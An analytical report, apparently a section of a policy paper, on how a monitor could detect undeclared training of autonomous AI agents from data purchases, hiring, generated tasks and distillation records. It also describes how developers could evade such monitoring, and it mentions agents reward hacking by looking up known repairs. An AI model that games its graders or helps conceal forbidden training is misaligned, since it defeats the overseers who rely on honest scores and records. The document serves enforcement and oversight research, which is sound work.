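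Demonstrations are clearer evidence of training than graders are, because recorded solutions are useful mainly as material to imitate. But they don't show that the developer is training an agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that supervised training had been growing especially for tool calling, which a permitted assistant has to learn. Long scoring rubrics aren't decisive either. 硅星人Pro reports that some tasks have more than a hundred criteria, but also that UniPat's ExpertEval, a test for medicine, finance and law, has about 22 per question.

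Paying four or five times as much for exclusivity shows that a buyer values secrecy, but it is weak evidence of a violation because most environment builders sell under exclusive contracts. A lawful developer may want to keep a new product from its competitors, or to keep test questions out of other models' training data. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president of Mercor, told 硅星人Pro that a laboratory and a vendor sometimes design a dataset together for that laboratory alone. Joint design should leave more for a monitor to read, since the two sides have to exchange drafts and explain what they want.

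A large order can help to rule out testing, but a small one could still be for training. In a guide published in September, Mercor described training one of Alibaba's open Qwen models on 1,928 tasks. According to EconoTimes, this raised the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt from 16.11 to 27.29 percent on a separate test of 480 tasks. ExpertEval, which is only a test, is larger than Mercor's training set, with 3,213 cases. A team that trains models told 硅星人Pro that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a model quite strong in one field. Few tests are that large, so an order of 50,000 tasks would almost certainly be for training. But the developer might be training a narrow tool rather than an autonomous agent. A developer could also order fewer tasks and create variations itself. The 硅星人Pro article describes buyers turning 100,000 items into 300,000 by varying their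 form.

### Tencent's list

Roko's Basilisk recounts from the Forbes investigation that Tencent requested data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. The request shows how much a monitor can infer from the subject of an order. Tencent was building agents openly, so its request leaves open what the same list would mean coming from a company that claimed to build only tools.

A purchase of finance tasks would do very little to show whether the buyer is training an autonomous agent or ordinary tool use, because a bank will pay for an assistant that reads accounts correctly whether or not the assistant can act alone. 硅星人Pro observes that Anthropic and OpenAI work through finance, law, cybersecurity and science roughly in order of economic value.

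Cybersecurity data has the same commercial explanation, since a company could use it to build a tool that finds weaknesses in its customers' programs. Buying it might still justify a closer look, because a model that can find a weakness may be able to exploit it. Purchases of programming tasks would be weaker grounds for suspicion, since ChinaTalk cautions that these tasks do not necessarily make a model good at hacking. A typical programming task points the model to a known bug and supplies tests for the repair, whereas an attacker has to find an unknown flaw in someone else's system and exploit it.

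The request for data on self-improving AI is the most suggestive of the three. AI research involves choosing an experiment, running it and deciding what to try next, which is close to the definition of an autonomous agent. But the phrase could refer either to a model that carries out AI research or to one that merely learns from its own corrected mistakes. Developers also buy research tasks for ordinary reasons. Kourabi and Patel say that teams at Google DeepMind have been particularly interested in machine learning tasks, and Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments in which models try to train a small language model as fast as possible. A company that sells a programming assistant to AI engineers could use such tasks, as could a company checking that its model cannot do AI research.

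A monitor can infer more from the combination than from any one item, because few narrow products would need data on all three subjects. A general assistant might need all three, so the list would be grounds for asking a hypothetical tools-only counterpart of Tencent for the full specification, but not for accusing it of a violation.

### How much should an order raise suspicion?

Nobody has measured how often lawful developers and violators place particular orders, so the figures in this example are assumptions. Of 2,000 developers, 100 (5 percent) are secretly training forbidden agents. Large orders for computer-use environments, in which a model operates programs through the screen, come from 80 percent of the violators and from 40 percent of the lawful developers, who want them for assistants or tests. The monitor therefore sees such orders from 80 violators and 760 lawful developers.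 An order nearly doubles the probability that a developer is a violator, from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent (80 of 840), but more than nine in ten of the buyers are still lawful developers.

Now suppose the monitor can recognize a more distinctive order, for live environments in many professions and for tasks that take a person several days, with no human guidance after the first instruction. Half of the violators (50) and 5 percent of the lawful developers (95) place such an order, so the probability that a buyer is a violator rises to 50 in 145, or about 34 percent. The monitor could find half of the violators by inspecting all 145 buyers. Finding 80 of the 100 violators through the more common order would take 840 inspections.

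Once a developer is known to have placed the distinctive order, learning that it also placed the common one may add no evidence. If everyone who places the distinctive order also places the common one, the probability stays at 34 percent. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios, 2 for the common order and 10 for the distinctive one, would wrongly raise it to 51 percent.

Finding no large computer-use order lowers the probability that a developer is a violator only while most violators who place such orders do so openly. If all 80 of them do, the developers with no order are 20 violators and 1,140 lawful developers, so the probability that any one of them is a violator falls from 5 percent to 20 in 1,160, or 1.7 percent. If half of the 80 start to conceal their orders, 60 violators will appear to have bought nothing, and the probability for an apparent non-buyer returns to 5 percent (60 in 1,200).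 If more than half conceal them, developers with no visible order become slightly more likely than average to be violators, and those who buy openly slightly less likely.

### Where the rule draws the line

The assumption that 40 percent of lawful developers place a large computer-use order depends on what the law lets them build. Few would need environments in which a model operates other programs if they could train only assistants that search, calculate and answer, but many more would if they could train agents for a single field. The table varies only this share, keeping the assumptions that 5 percent of developers are violators and that 80 percent of violators place such an order.

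| What the rule forbids | What developers may still train | Assumed share of lawful developers placing the order | Chance that a buyer is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model that operates software beyond looking things up | Assistants that search, calculate and answer | 5% | 46% |
| General autonomous agents | Tools, and agents for one field | 40% | 9.5% |
| General autonomous agents above a set level of ability | Tools, narrow agents and weaker general agents | 70% | 5.7% |

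The same order is fairly strong evidence of a violation under the first rule but almost worthless as evidence under the third. The first rule would be easier to enforce by tracking purchases, but it would outlaw a system that enters invoices, which hardly anyone considers dangerous. It would also make many ordinary companies potential violators, so the 5 percent starting figure might be too low. Under the third rule, the monitor would learn more by testing the finished model than by reading orders, because a weak agent and a strong one can train on the same tasks.

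Purchases would be least useful as evidence under a rule that allowed any model as long as a person approved each of its actions. Approval is usually a setting in the software around the model. A developer could train the model in the same environments whether approval would be on or off, sell it with approval switched on and later switch it off.

A ban on general agents would also have to deal with combined models. Suppose a developer lawfully trains one agent for accounting, another for law and a third for medicine, and then violates the ban by merging them. Every purchase was legal, and the merging might require no further purchases. Lawmakers could count all of a developer's narrow agents together, or require a report before anyone combines them. Without such a provision, a monitor might have every contract and still be unable to show that any of them was for a forbidden purpose.

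### What the contract would have to show

Suppose two developers each order 2,000 tasks in the same replica of an office suite at $500 a task, so each invoice is for $1 million. In the first order, the model answers questions about a company's files. It may read documents but not change them, it stops after ten commands, and it asks the user when a question is unclear. In the second, the model must complete a job from a manager's vague instruction. It may send email, spend money and alter records, it can run up to 300 commands, and it loses points for asking for help. A monitor could tell the orders apart in minutes from the task specifications, but not from the invoices.

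The most useful documents would therefore be sample tasks with their graders, the list of commands the model may use, and any limit on how long it may work. A list of occupations would show the intended range if the monitor could add up orders across vendors. A licence that allowed only testing might also help, although the vendor would struggle to check that the buyer complied.

Technical requirements could distinguish training from testing. In RL, a model may try each task 64 times or more, so a training step with 100 tasks would need 6,400 copies of the environment, possibly all at once. Kourabi and Patel report that Kimi's developer can run more than 10,000 at a time. A contract that required this capacity would suggest RL. But a large test can also need many copies, and 硅星人Pro reports that heavy evaluation runs sometimes made environments crash in 2025.

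Correspondence about data quality may be more conclusive. 硅星人Pro reports that Chinese developers have begun to check purchased data by ablation, training a model with and without the data and comparing the results. They then stop buying from vendors whose data doesn't help. If a developer wrote to complain that a vendor's tasks had failed this check, it would be admitting that it had trained on them, and it might even name the skill that failed to improve.

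A careful buyer can keep most of this information out of the vendor's files. It could order a working office suite with no tasks, describe it as a test system, and have its own staff write the instructions and graders. The vendor could then answer every question truthfully without knowing what the model would be trained to do.

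## Could a developer simply build the environments itself?

A developer whose own staff write the tasks could also have them build the environments, and then no vendor would have records for a monitor to read. This looks feasible for a small project. Fifteen to twenty people could probably produce in a year what Mercor used in September 2026 to make an open model noticeably better at office work. Training an agent across hundreds of professions takes far more people, and even OpenAI, which has its own data team, relies on outside firms to find those people.

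### How much work has moved in-house?

Nobody has published the share of agent task data that developers make for themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" as laboratories built up data teams. The reasons Barber and Denain list are secrecy, vendors' margins, and developers' own expertise in fields such as AI research, where few contractors know more than their staff.

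Developers could save a growing amount by avoiding a vendor's margin. According to 茄子, Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects it to reach 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030. By hiring the same experts directly, a developer that spends $1 million with Mercor could save up to $330,000 at a 33 percent margin, or up to $560,000 at 56 percent, less the cost of managing them.

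OpenAI has moved some of the work in-house but still buys a great deal. Its job advertisement *Program Manager, Human Data* offers $207,000 to $230,000 a year for someone to write instructions for the company's AI trainers, define what counts as success, check results with internal tools and work closely with outside vendors. Project Stagecraft, the simulation of hundreds of occupations, is also OpenAI's, and it employs thousands of contractors recruited by Handshake. Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions*, reports that Handshake reviews each submission twice before OpenAI reviews it a third time.

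Figures from the second half of 2026 suggest that outside labour remains important. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) cites internal documents showing that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors. Mercor's sales were still rising, which would be surprising if its main customers were replacing it. xAI has gone further than OpenAI by hiring its tutors directly from the start, so a monitor would have to look for them on xAI's payroll rather than in a vendor's accounts.

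Large Chinese developers could afford to make more of their own data, but many prefer to buy it. An industry insider quoted in Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) says this is because researchers win promotion for papers and new model designs, so nobody wants to lead the data work. A purchasing manager added that departments have budgets to use up and that using outside firms distances developers from legally doubtful work. Under a ban on agent training, that distance would protect the developer less, because the outside firm could become a witness.

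### Data from users and from dead companies

A developer with a popular product can get training data from its users. Kourabi and Patel credit such data for the competitive models of Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming assistants without a large laboratory's resources. A record of someone using an assistant can include the request, the files involved and whether the user kept the result, which makes it close to a finished task with a grader. A company that lawfully sells a programming tool could collect thousands of these records and later train an agent on them without buying environments or task data.

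Google has more knowledge to build environments from than almost anyone, because its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use its office software. Kourabi and Patel expected internal politics to delay the use of that knowledge in training more than any technical difficulty would. Google has also tightened limits on automated copying of Gmail, which makes it harder for others to build a replica.

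People often have to read user data before a developer can learn from it, and they can reveal what the developer is doing. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked internal documents to show that workers were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. The leak exposed the project even though it needed no outside environments. But prompts alone are weak evidence of agent training, because they show what users wanted and not the steps an agent would take to do it.

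Developers without suitable users can buy records from companies that have such users. 硅星人Pro reports that when the founder of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends, the friend advised selling the app's data. Industry sources said that one record of user behaviour could sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan. An app company would not appear on a monitor's list of data vendors.

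Failed companies are another source. Forbes' *AI's New Training Data* reports that the captioning company cielo24 sold 13 years of workplace messages, emails and project tickets for "hundreds of thousands of dollars" when it closed. cielo24 used SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups shut down and has since opened a marketplace for such data. Companies can also license their source code there, according to Gizmodo. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure handled nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for founders. That averages little more than $10,000 a deal, so cielo24's price was probably unusually high.

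These archives can fill a simulated company with realistic correspondence that would otherwise take professionals days to invent. The developer would still have to write tasks and graders. Buying the archives would also involve outsiders, because the founders and the closing firm would know of the sale, though they might know only a middleman's name.

### What Mercor achieved with 1,928 tasks

Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents*, a guide published on 1 September 2026, is the best public evidence of how much data a small project needs. Mercor and the team behind SkyRL, a free program for RL, trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large Alibaba model that anyone can download, on 1,928 off-the-shelf tasks. The tasks cover consulting, investment banking and corporate law, and many share one simulated company.

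Training raised the model's first-attempt success rate from 16.11 to 27.29 percent, or from about 77 to 131 of the 480 test tasks, all set in companies that did not appear in the training tasks. An earlier experiment used even less data: Mercor (2026) supplied 874 tasks set in 50 simulated companies, and training on them nearly doubled another open model's score.

Mercor was describing its own product and had written both the training tasks and the test. The two sets have the same format, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with it. But most of the improvement remained when the researchers replaced the model's tools with very different ones, and the model also improved on Terminal-Bench, a separate test of command-line work. Mercor published the code, the trained model and records of the test attempts, so others can check the scores, but they would have to buy the 1,928 tasks to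 repeat the training exactly.

The resulting agent was still fairly weak, failing almost three-quarters of the tasks at the first attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 82.4 percent on Mercor's leaderboard for the same benchmark, which may use a revised set of tasks. The Qwen model could already operate software before the experiment, so the 1,928 tasks improved an existing agent. This matters for detection because a developer that downloads such a model benefits from any data Alibaba bought to train it.

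The guide would make the work easier for a developer with no vendor. Mercor documents its task format so that others can substitute their own data, and the 480 test tasks are free to download with all their files. A developer could copy the design of these tasks or train on the tasks themselves.

The experiment also needed little hardware. Mercor gives a 12:8 ratio of machines generating attempts to machines doing the training. If those are the actual machine counts, and each machine had the usual eight chips, the run used 160 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's shipping container holds 100 chips, so two containers would have been enough.

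### What would the same set cost to make?

At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, 1,928 tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. A single ordinary contract can cost that much, so even a developer that bought the set would not stand out for its spending.

The labour is harder to estimate because nobody has published how long such tasks take to write. If each takes ten hours, the set would take 19,280 hours, or roughly ten person-years. At the rate reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), ten hours of an attorney's time would cost $4,000, twice the top of the usual price range. If two-thirds of a $2,000 price goes to the contractor, it pays for little more than three hours at that rate. Either many tasks take less than ten hours or most experts earn much less than $400 an hour. Stagecraft's minimum rate is $50 an hour. At ten hours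 per task, hourly rates of $50 to $400 would put wages for the whole set between about $1 million and $7.7 million.

Someone also has to create the simulated companies. Dagher describes a Mercor test suite for which 256 professionals each spent five to ten days doing this. That implies 1,280 to 2,560 working days, or another five to ten person-years. Both kinds of work together come to 15 to 20 person-years, not counting the engineers who make the software run. A large technology company could assign that many employees without noticeably changing its accounts.

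Computing may cost more than the tasks, depending on how the developer trains. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) explain Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assume 64 attempts at each task, with 500,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, at $15 per million tokens. This comes to $480 per task for one training run, and they assume that a developer uses each task in five runs. Computing for 1,928 tasks would then cost $4.6 million.

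Mercor's settings give a much lower figure. The model made 16 attempts at each task, each running to at most about 128,000 tokens, so by Mechanize's method one pass through the whole set would cost no more than about $59,000. Erdil and his co-authors, whose company sells carefully made tasks, argue convincingly against cheap tasks for a leading laboratory, but a small secret project could accept wasting some attempts on mediocre tasks written by its own staff.

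The answer depends on the size of the project. The billion dollars that Anthropic discussed spending on environments would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. The table compares projects of different sizes under the same assumptions, excluding the labour of building the simulated companies.

| Number of tasks | Price from vendors | Labour at ten hours a task | Computing at $2,400 a task |
|---|---|---|---|
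| 1,928 | $0.4–3.9 million | about 10 person-years | $4.6 million |
| 20,000 | $4–40 million | 100 person-years | $48 million |
| 500,000 | $100 million–$1 billion | 2,500 person-years | $1.2 billion |

A developer could hide the first project among its existing staff. The third would need 2,500 experts for a year, and recruiting them without anyone outside noticing would be hard. Generating tasks automatically could reduce the number of people needed.

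### Why developers still use vendors

Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, thinks that data and environment start-ups lack a lasting advantage over competitors. Z Finance reports that founders in China have admitted much the same, and that many vendors depend mainly on personal contacts at the developers. If that is right, developers could replace much of what they buy from small vendors.

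Large vendors are harder to replace because they can find people quickly. A developer that needs 50 tax accountants next week and 50 nurses the week after has little reason to employ either group permanently. OpenAI had its own data team but still used Handshake to staff Stagecraft, which covers occupations as different as soil science and commercial flying. A secret developer could avoid the need to hire so many specialists quickly by covering fewer fields or working more slowly. In Mercor's experiment, training on tasks from only three professions still improved the model's work at the command line.

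The developer would also need people to supervise the experts, and a researcher told Barber and Denain that such people are hard to find. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that even on OpenAI's projects, several contractors were fired for getting a chatbot to do their work. A small team of employees in one office would be easier to supervise than thousands of people working from home.

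Buying tasks doesn't spare a developer the technical work, either. Mercor's researchers found that the tool for editing slides returned nothing even when an edit succeeded, and that the tool for reading PDFs scrambled tables. Repairing such faults raised a smaller model's average score from 22.74 to 28.69 percent before any training. The researchers also had to replace the software that compared files before and after an attempt, because the model could hardly learn from tasks graded with it. A developer that can make these repairs already has many of the skills needed to build environments itself.

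### What in-house work leaves behind

A monitor who suspected in-house work could check whether a developer employs lawyers, bankers or doctors who do no legal, financial or medical work for it. Job advertisements would be easier to find, and Barber and Denain cite postings by xAI and Anthropic as evidence of in-house building. But a developer of permitted assistants also needs experts to write and check answers, so employing or advertising for them would be weak evidence of agent training. An advertisement for someone to build environments in which a model runs a business unaided would be stronger evidence, but a careful developer would not publish one.

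A developer that builds its own environments may still need outside services to run them. In Mercor's experiment, the company Modal supplied the sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which the model worked, and the large model made up to 300 attempts at once. The software also sent so many grading requests to another AI model that the researchers had to work around its usage limits. The providers of such services could see thousands of attempts at the same tasks, and a grading request might contain the scoring rules. A developer with enough computers could run both services itself, and then no outside provider would have these records.

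A developer would need fewer employees than a vendor has contractors, but its employees would know whom they work for. If each of 20 employees had a 1 percent chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. If 300 contractors each had the same 1 percent chance, but only one in ten knew the client's name, the chance that at least one of those who knew it spoke out would be about 26 percent. Moving the work in-house therefore reduces the risk of exposure by less than the difference in numbers suggests, unless the developer can choose employees who are much less likely to talk.

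## Do machine-made tasks remove the need to buy?

If each task took an expert ten hours to write, 500,000 tasks would occupy about 2,500 experts for a year, and a developer could hardly recruit that many people in secret. But software can now produce tasks in large numbers with very little human work. A developer could probably manage without a vendor for programming, web search and routine use of office tools. There is much less evidence that it could do so for fields such as law and medicine, where only an expert can tell whether an answer is good.

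### Turning old repairs into tasks

Code-sharing sites hold millions of bugs that people have already described and fixed, and many can become tasks. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the whole process. They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from more than 30,000 GitHub repositories written mainly in Python. Their software kept a change only if the project had accepted it and it resolved one reported problem, touched no more than 15 files, and added or altered tests. About 153,400 changes remained.

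The software then split each change into the repair, which became the reference solution, and the tests, which became the grader. Installation is harder to automate, because a program often needs particular versions of other programs before it will run. A language model read each project's instructions, wrote up to three installation recipes and corrected them when they produced errors. In 31 percent of the repositories, this worked for at least one task. Finally, the software checked each task by running the tests before and after the repair. That left 21,336 tasks, about 5 percent of the original changes.

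Passing this check doesn't make a task fair. The bug report may be too vague to act on, or the tests may reject a correct repair that differs from the original. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human ratings of similar tasks to spot such faults, but it judged the tests correctly only 67 percent of the time. It judged the reports' clarity correctly 79 percent of the time, but 329 of the 413 reports used to check it had the same rating, so giving every report that rating would have done as well.

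Newer collections are larger. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) contains 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, plus more than 120,000 made from code changes without a linked bug report, and nobody checked them by hand. Developers also build such tasks privately. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an internal system that turned about 236,000 public code changes into 30,000 to 60,000 tasks for training coding agents.

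### Breaking programs that work

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) starts with a working program and plants bugs in it. A language model may rewrite a function badly or undo an earlier improvement. A simple script may delete a condition or change an operator, and another step combines several bugs into a harder one. After each change, *SWE-smith* runs the program's existing tests and keeps the bug only if it makes at least one test fail. About half of the candidate bugs meet this condition. A language model then writes a bug report for the agent to work from.

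Generating 50,137 tasks in 128 repositories cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time. That sum covered bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks. Reports for the rest would have added about $1,000, so a complete task costs roughly five cents before labour, compared with the $200 to $2,000 that vendors charge.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model learns as much from artificial bugs as from real ones. They trained a small model on 507 successful repairs of each kind of bug and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people have checked. The model solved 9.2 percent of them after training on reversed human changes, 8.8 percent after training on functions that a model had rewritten, and 8.6 percent after training on bugs made by a script. These differences are within the margin of error. It did clearly worse, at 5.7 percent, only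 after training on bugs that a model had been told to insert directly.

In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), researchers at Meta object that SWE-smith's tasks are not guaranteed to be realistic. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to fix this by training a model to plant bugs, using real bug fixes in reverse as training data. Two versions of the model produced the more realistic bug in 55.9 and 61.2 percent of comparisons, a modest improvement.

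### What developers say they use

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its own model, shows that these methods are used in production. The 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub were part of a set of about 85,000 agent tasks, and the paper describes all the instructions as taken from the internet or generated by machine. The largest group was 50,275 web-search tasks, for which copies of the model wrote questions, proposed answers and checked them.

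For another 4,417 tasks, the model built the environments as well. To make a trip-planning task, it collects data from the internet and stores it in a database. It writes tools for the agent, such as one that lists the hotels in a city. Then it writes a simple task, a program that solves it and a program that checks the answer. It corrects both programs until the solution passes. The solving program can use only the tools, so the task cannot depend on information the agent cannot reach. The model then makes the task harder step by step, adding tools where needed. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments.

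DeepSeek tested these environments by training a model on them alone. The model's scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks that were not used in training. Training only on search and coding didn't improve those scores, so the generated environments taught skills that the more plentiful coding tasks did not. DeepSeek did not compare the generated tasks with the same number of human-written ones, which might have worked better.

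To train its Kimi K2 model, Moonshot gathered descriptions of more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 others, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). Software simulated each tool's replies and tracked what had changed, while language models played the users. Another model checked each attempt against a rubric and discarded the failures, which left tens of thousands of trajectories for supervised training. Moonshot acknowledges in the report that simulations are not fully faithful, and it ran real code for programming tasks. It also used human annotation and instructions written by experts.

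Kourabi and Patel believe that Moonshot bought from Surge. Moonshot could already generate agent data itself, so the improvement in its later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, is weak evidence that it bought any.

DeepSeek's newer paper, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), reports that the model is beginning to build its own training tasks but that this ability "remains far from perfect". DeepSeek also builds tasks from failures that its employees report and from coding sessions recorded by employees and "external partners". A monitor who could find those partners would still have witnesses outside the company.

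### Generating whole environments

*Agent-World* (2026) describes two ways to make an environment without copying a real service. A developer can have a model write a working program, or have a model imitate one.

*Agent World Model* (2026) takes the first approach and generates 1,000 environments, each with its own database. After an agent attempts a task, a program compares the database with its earlier state and passes the result to a model that scores the attempt. Two human-made collections used for comparison have three and five environments. *SoftwareGym* (2026) generates applications with screens that an agent can operate, because an agent that practises on the same few programs may learn their quirks instead of general skills. *Fara-1.5* (2026) likewise found that variety of environments mattered more than the amount of data. The project made only six environments, including an email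 program and a calendar, and began by recording people at work in similar software.

Some methods need hardly any starting material. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) derives all its tasks from 60 originals. A developer that could expand a few tasks on self-improving AI by itself would not need to request such data from a vendor, as Tencent did in the most suspicious item on its list. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) does not even need a language model to generate tasks. It uses fixed rules to create fictional worlds and questions about them that require an agent to connect several facts. The rules guarantee that the answers are correct, and generating them costs nothing. Agents trained in these worlds became better at searching for real information.

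In the second approach, a language model predicts what a real environment would return:

next observation ≈ prediction from (description of the environment, history so far, latest action)

Some changes are invisible at first, which makes simulation difficult. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which may produce no message. If the agent looks for the file 50 steps later, the simulator must still show it as gone. Alibaba's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) simulates seven kinds of environment, including web browsers, Android phones and command lines. Agents trained in it did better than agents trained only in real environments, partly because researchers could introduce rare problems on purpose.

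*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) replaces even the experiment with a prediction. When an agent proposes code for an AI research task, a model predicts the result, and training uses the predicted score. This saves the time needed to run the code, but it rewards the agent for work that is predicted to succeed, and the paper acknowledges that the prediction can differ from the real result.

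### Collections that anyone can download

A developer does not even need to run these systems, because SWE-rebench, its successor and SWE-smith are public. Together they contain more than 220,000 coding tasks, though some may overlap. Prime Intellect's Environments Hub covers more kinds of work. Barber and Denain report that the company's bounties have paid for environments based on well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and servers that connect models to outside software. The hub's environments use a lightweight software library instead of the packaged virtual computers common elsewhere.

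A developer can use these collections without a contract, specification or payment. The hosting site may record who downloaded what, but students, safety researchers and lawful developers download the same files, so even a complete download list would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of undeclared training. A careful developer could also use an account that nobody would connect with it.

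### Have newer models removed the limits?

Generated tasks used to be short, and the biggest change has been in their length. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) estimates how many turns an agent needs to finish a task. The median was 5 to 9 turns in existing sets of generated command-line tasks and 45 in the paper's own set, measured on the tasks that a test model could solve. Generating each accepted task cost about $1.08, not counting the cost of testing its difficulty. The set has only 105 tasks, so it doesn't show that the method works at the scale of a large training run.

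Tasks can also be made harder automatically. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) rewrites its tasks over 15 rounds. With four attempts at each task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90 percent of the tasks from the first round, 20 percent from the sixth and 2.5 percent from the last. *SPADE* (2026) trains the model that designs environments alongside the agent, so that the challenges get harder as the agent improves. These methods could remove the need for repeat orders of harder tasks, which would otherwise be among the better signs of continuing training.

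A model's failure at a task cannot show whether the task is hard or impossible. Several pipelines avoid this problem by generating a solution along with the task. DeepSeek's model writes a program that solves each task. When a task is made by planting a bug in code, undoing that change always repairs the code. DeepSeek also requires its own model to solve each task at least once in 100 attempts, which removes tasks that are possible but still too hard for the model. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would keep such a task if a person could solve it without seeing the answer, but that check again requires people.

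Reward hacking is harder to eliminate. Barber and Denain's interviewees still ranked it as their top concern in January 2026, although they said models did it less often than they had a year earlier. A model may search the web for a known repair or look at later versions of the code. Tasks taken from public repairs are especially vulnerable, but a model with internet access could also get around a planted bug by downloading the intact original. Developers have added defences. Moonshot separately checks for models that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an environment hardened against faults that corrupt scores. These measures reduce the problem, but they don't show that generated graders can run without human inspection.

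Judging expert work remains the biggest obstacle. DeepSeek chose tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify, such as planning a trip within a budget, but no simple program can check whether legal advice is sound. *QUEST* (2026) partly addresses this by generating detailed rubrics for research reports. Its largest model, trained on fully synthetic tasks, approached or surpassed closed research agents on eight benchmarks. But checking whether a report's citations support its claims is easier than judging a diagnosis or a merger plan. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) notes that even browser and computer use have far fewer training tasks than coding, and its own generated sets for RL contain only a few hundred tasks each.

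Experts may have to do much less, though. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), experts review real work scenarios from the semiconductor industry, and software turns them into environments and tasks. Suppose an expert spends one hour on each scenario and the software makes 20 usable tasks from it. Half a million tasks would then take 25,000 hours of expert time, or about 12 person-years instead of 2,500. On these invented figures, a developer might need only a small panel of experts instead of a vendor's whole workforce.

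The human contributions in these projects are small, but most of them involve someone a monitor could question.

| Project | What people still contributed |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | About 20 hours, mostly checking installations |
| *Fara-1.5* | Recordings of people using software, and example tasks |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Failure reports and coding sessions |
| *Micius-Flash* | Expert review of work scenarios |
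| *PhantomEnvironments* | The rules that generate the worlds |

Mercor's growing sales suggest that generated tasks can't yet fully replace purchased ones, because the leading developers probably wouldn't pay hundreds of dollars for a task if a one-dollar generated version trained their models as well. But a secret developer might accept a weaker agent, and so might not need to buy tasks.

### The company that supplies the demonstrations

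A task does not include a demonstration of how to do it well, and many developers get demonstrations from a stronger model. Yang and colleagues trained a model on 5,016 successful attempts, produced mainly by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8 to 40.2 percent. *OpenForgeRL* and *MintAct* (2026), which uses coding agents to build its environments, also rely on a stronger model's attempts. If the stronger model runs on another company's computers, that company receives the instructions, the results of each action and the model's replies, so it could see almost the whole trajectory. This is more than a vendor learns from selling a task.

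In a joint advisory of September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The alleged targets included "agentic functions" for DeepSeek and software engineering for Moonshot. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", and also quotes analysts who credit Chinese developers with more efficient methods.

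These remain allegations, and the agencies' account is inconsistent. They date DeepSeek's extraction for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made similar accusations earlier in the year. The agencies may have relied partly on those companies' records, in which case their advisory is not fully independent confirmation.

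The companies can see useful patterns in how accounts are used. According to Just Security, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which might look ordinary if Anthropic examined each account alone. The agencies advise American developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions used far more heavily than their price suggests. They also want companies to compare records, because the accused developers allegedly spread requests across several providers and hid behind resellers.

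A smaller project would be much harder to notice. Yang and colleagues made 17,906 attempts to collect their trajectories, each limited to 75 steps and $2, so they needed at most 1.3 million steps and about $36,000. An ordinary software company might spend that much on programming assistants. The content of the requests would be more revealing than the volume, because a company fixing its own software seldom asks a model to repair thousands of planted bugs in other people's programs. Even then, the developer might be training a permitted coding tool.

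A developer can avoid this exposure by using an open model as the teacher, much as Mercor's experiment used an open Qwen model as its starting point. If the developer ran the open model on its own computers, no outside company would see the requests. The demonstrations might be worse than those from the best closed models.

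## How do chains of subcontractors hide the end client?

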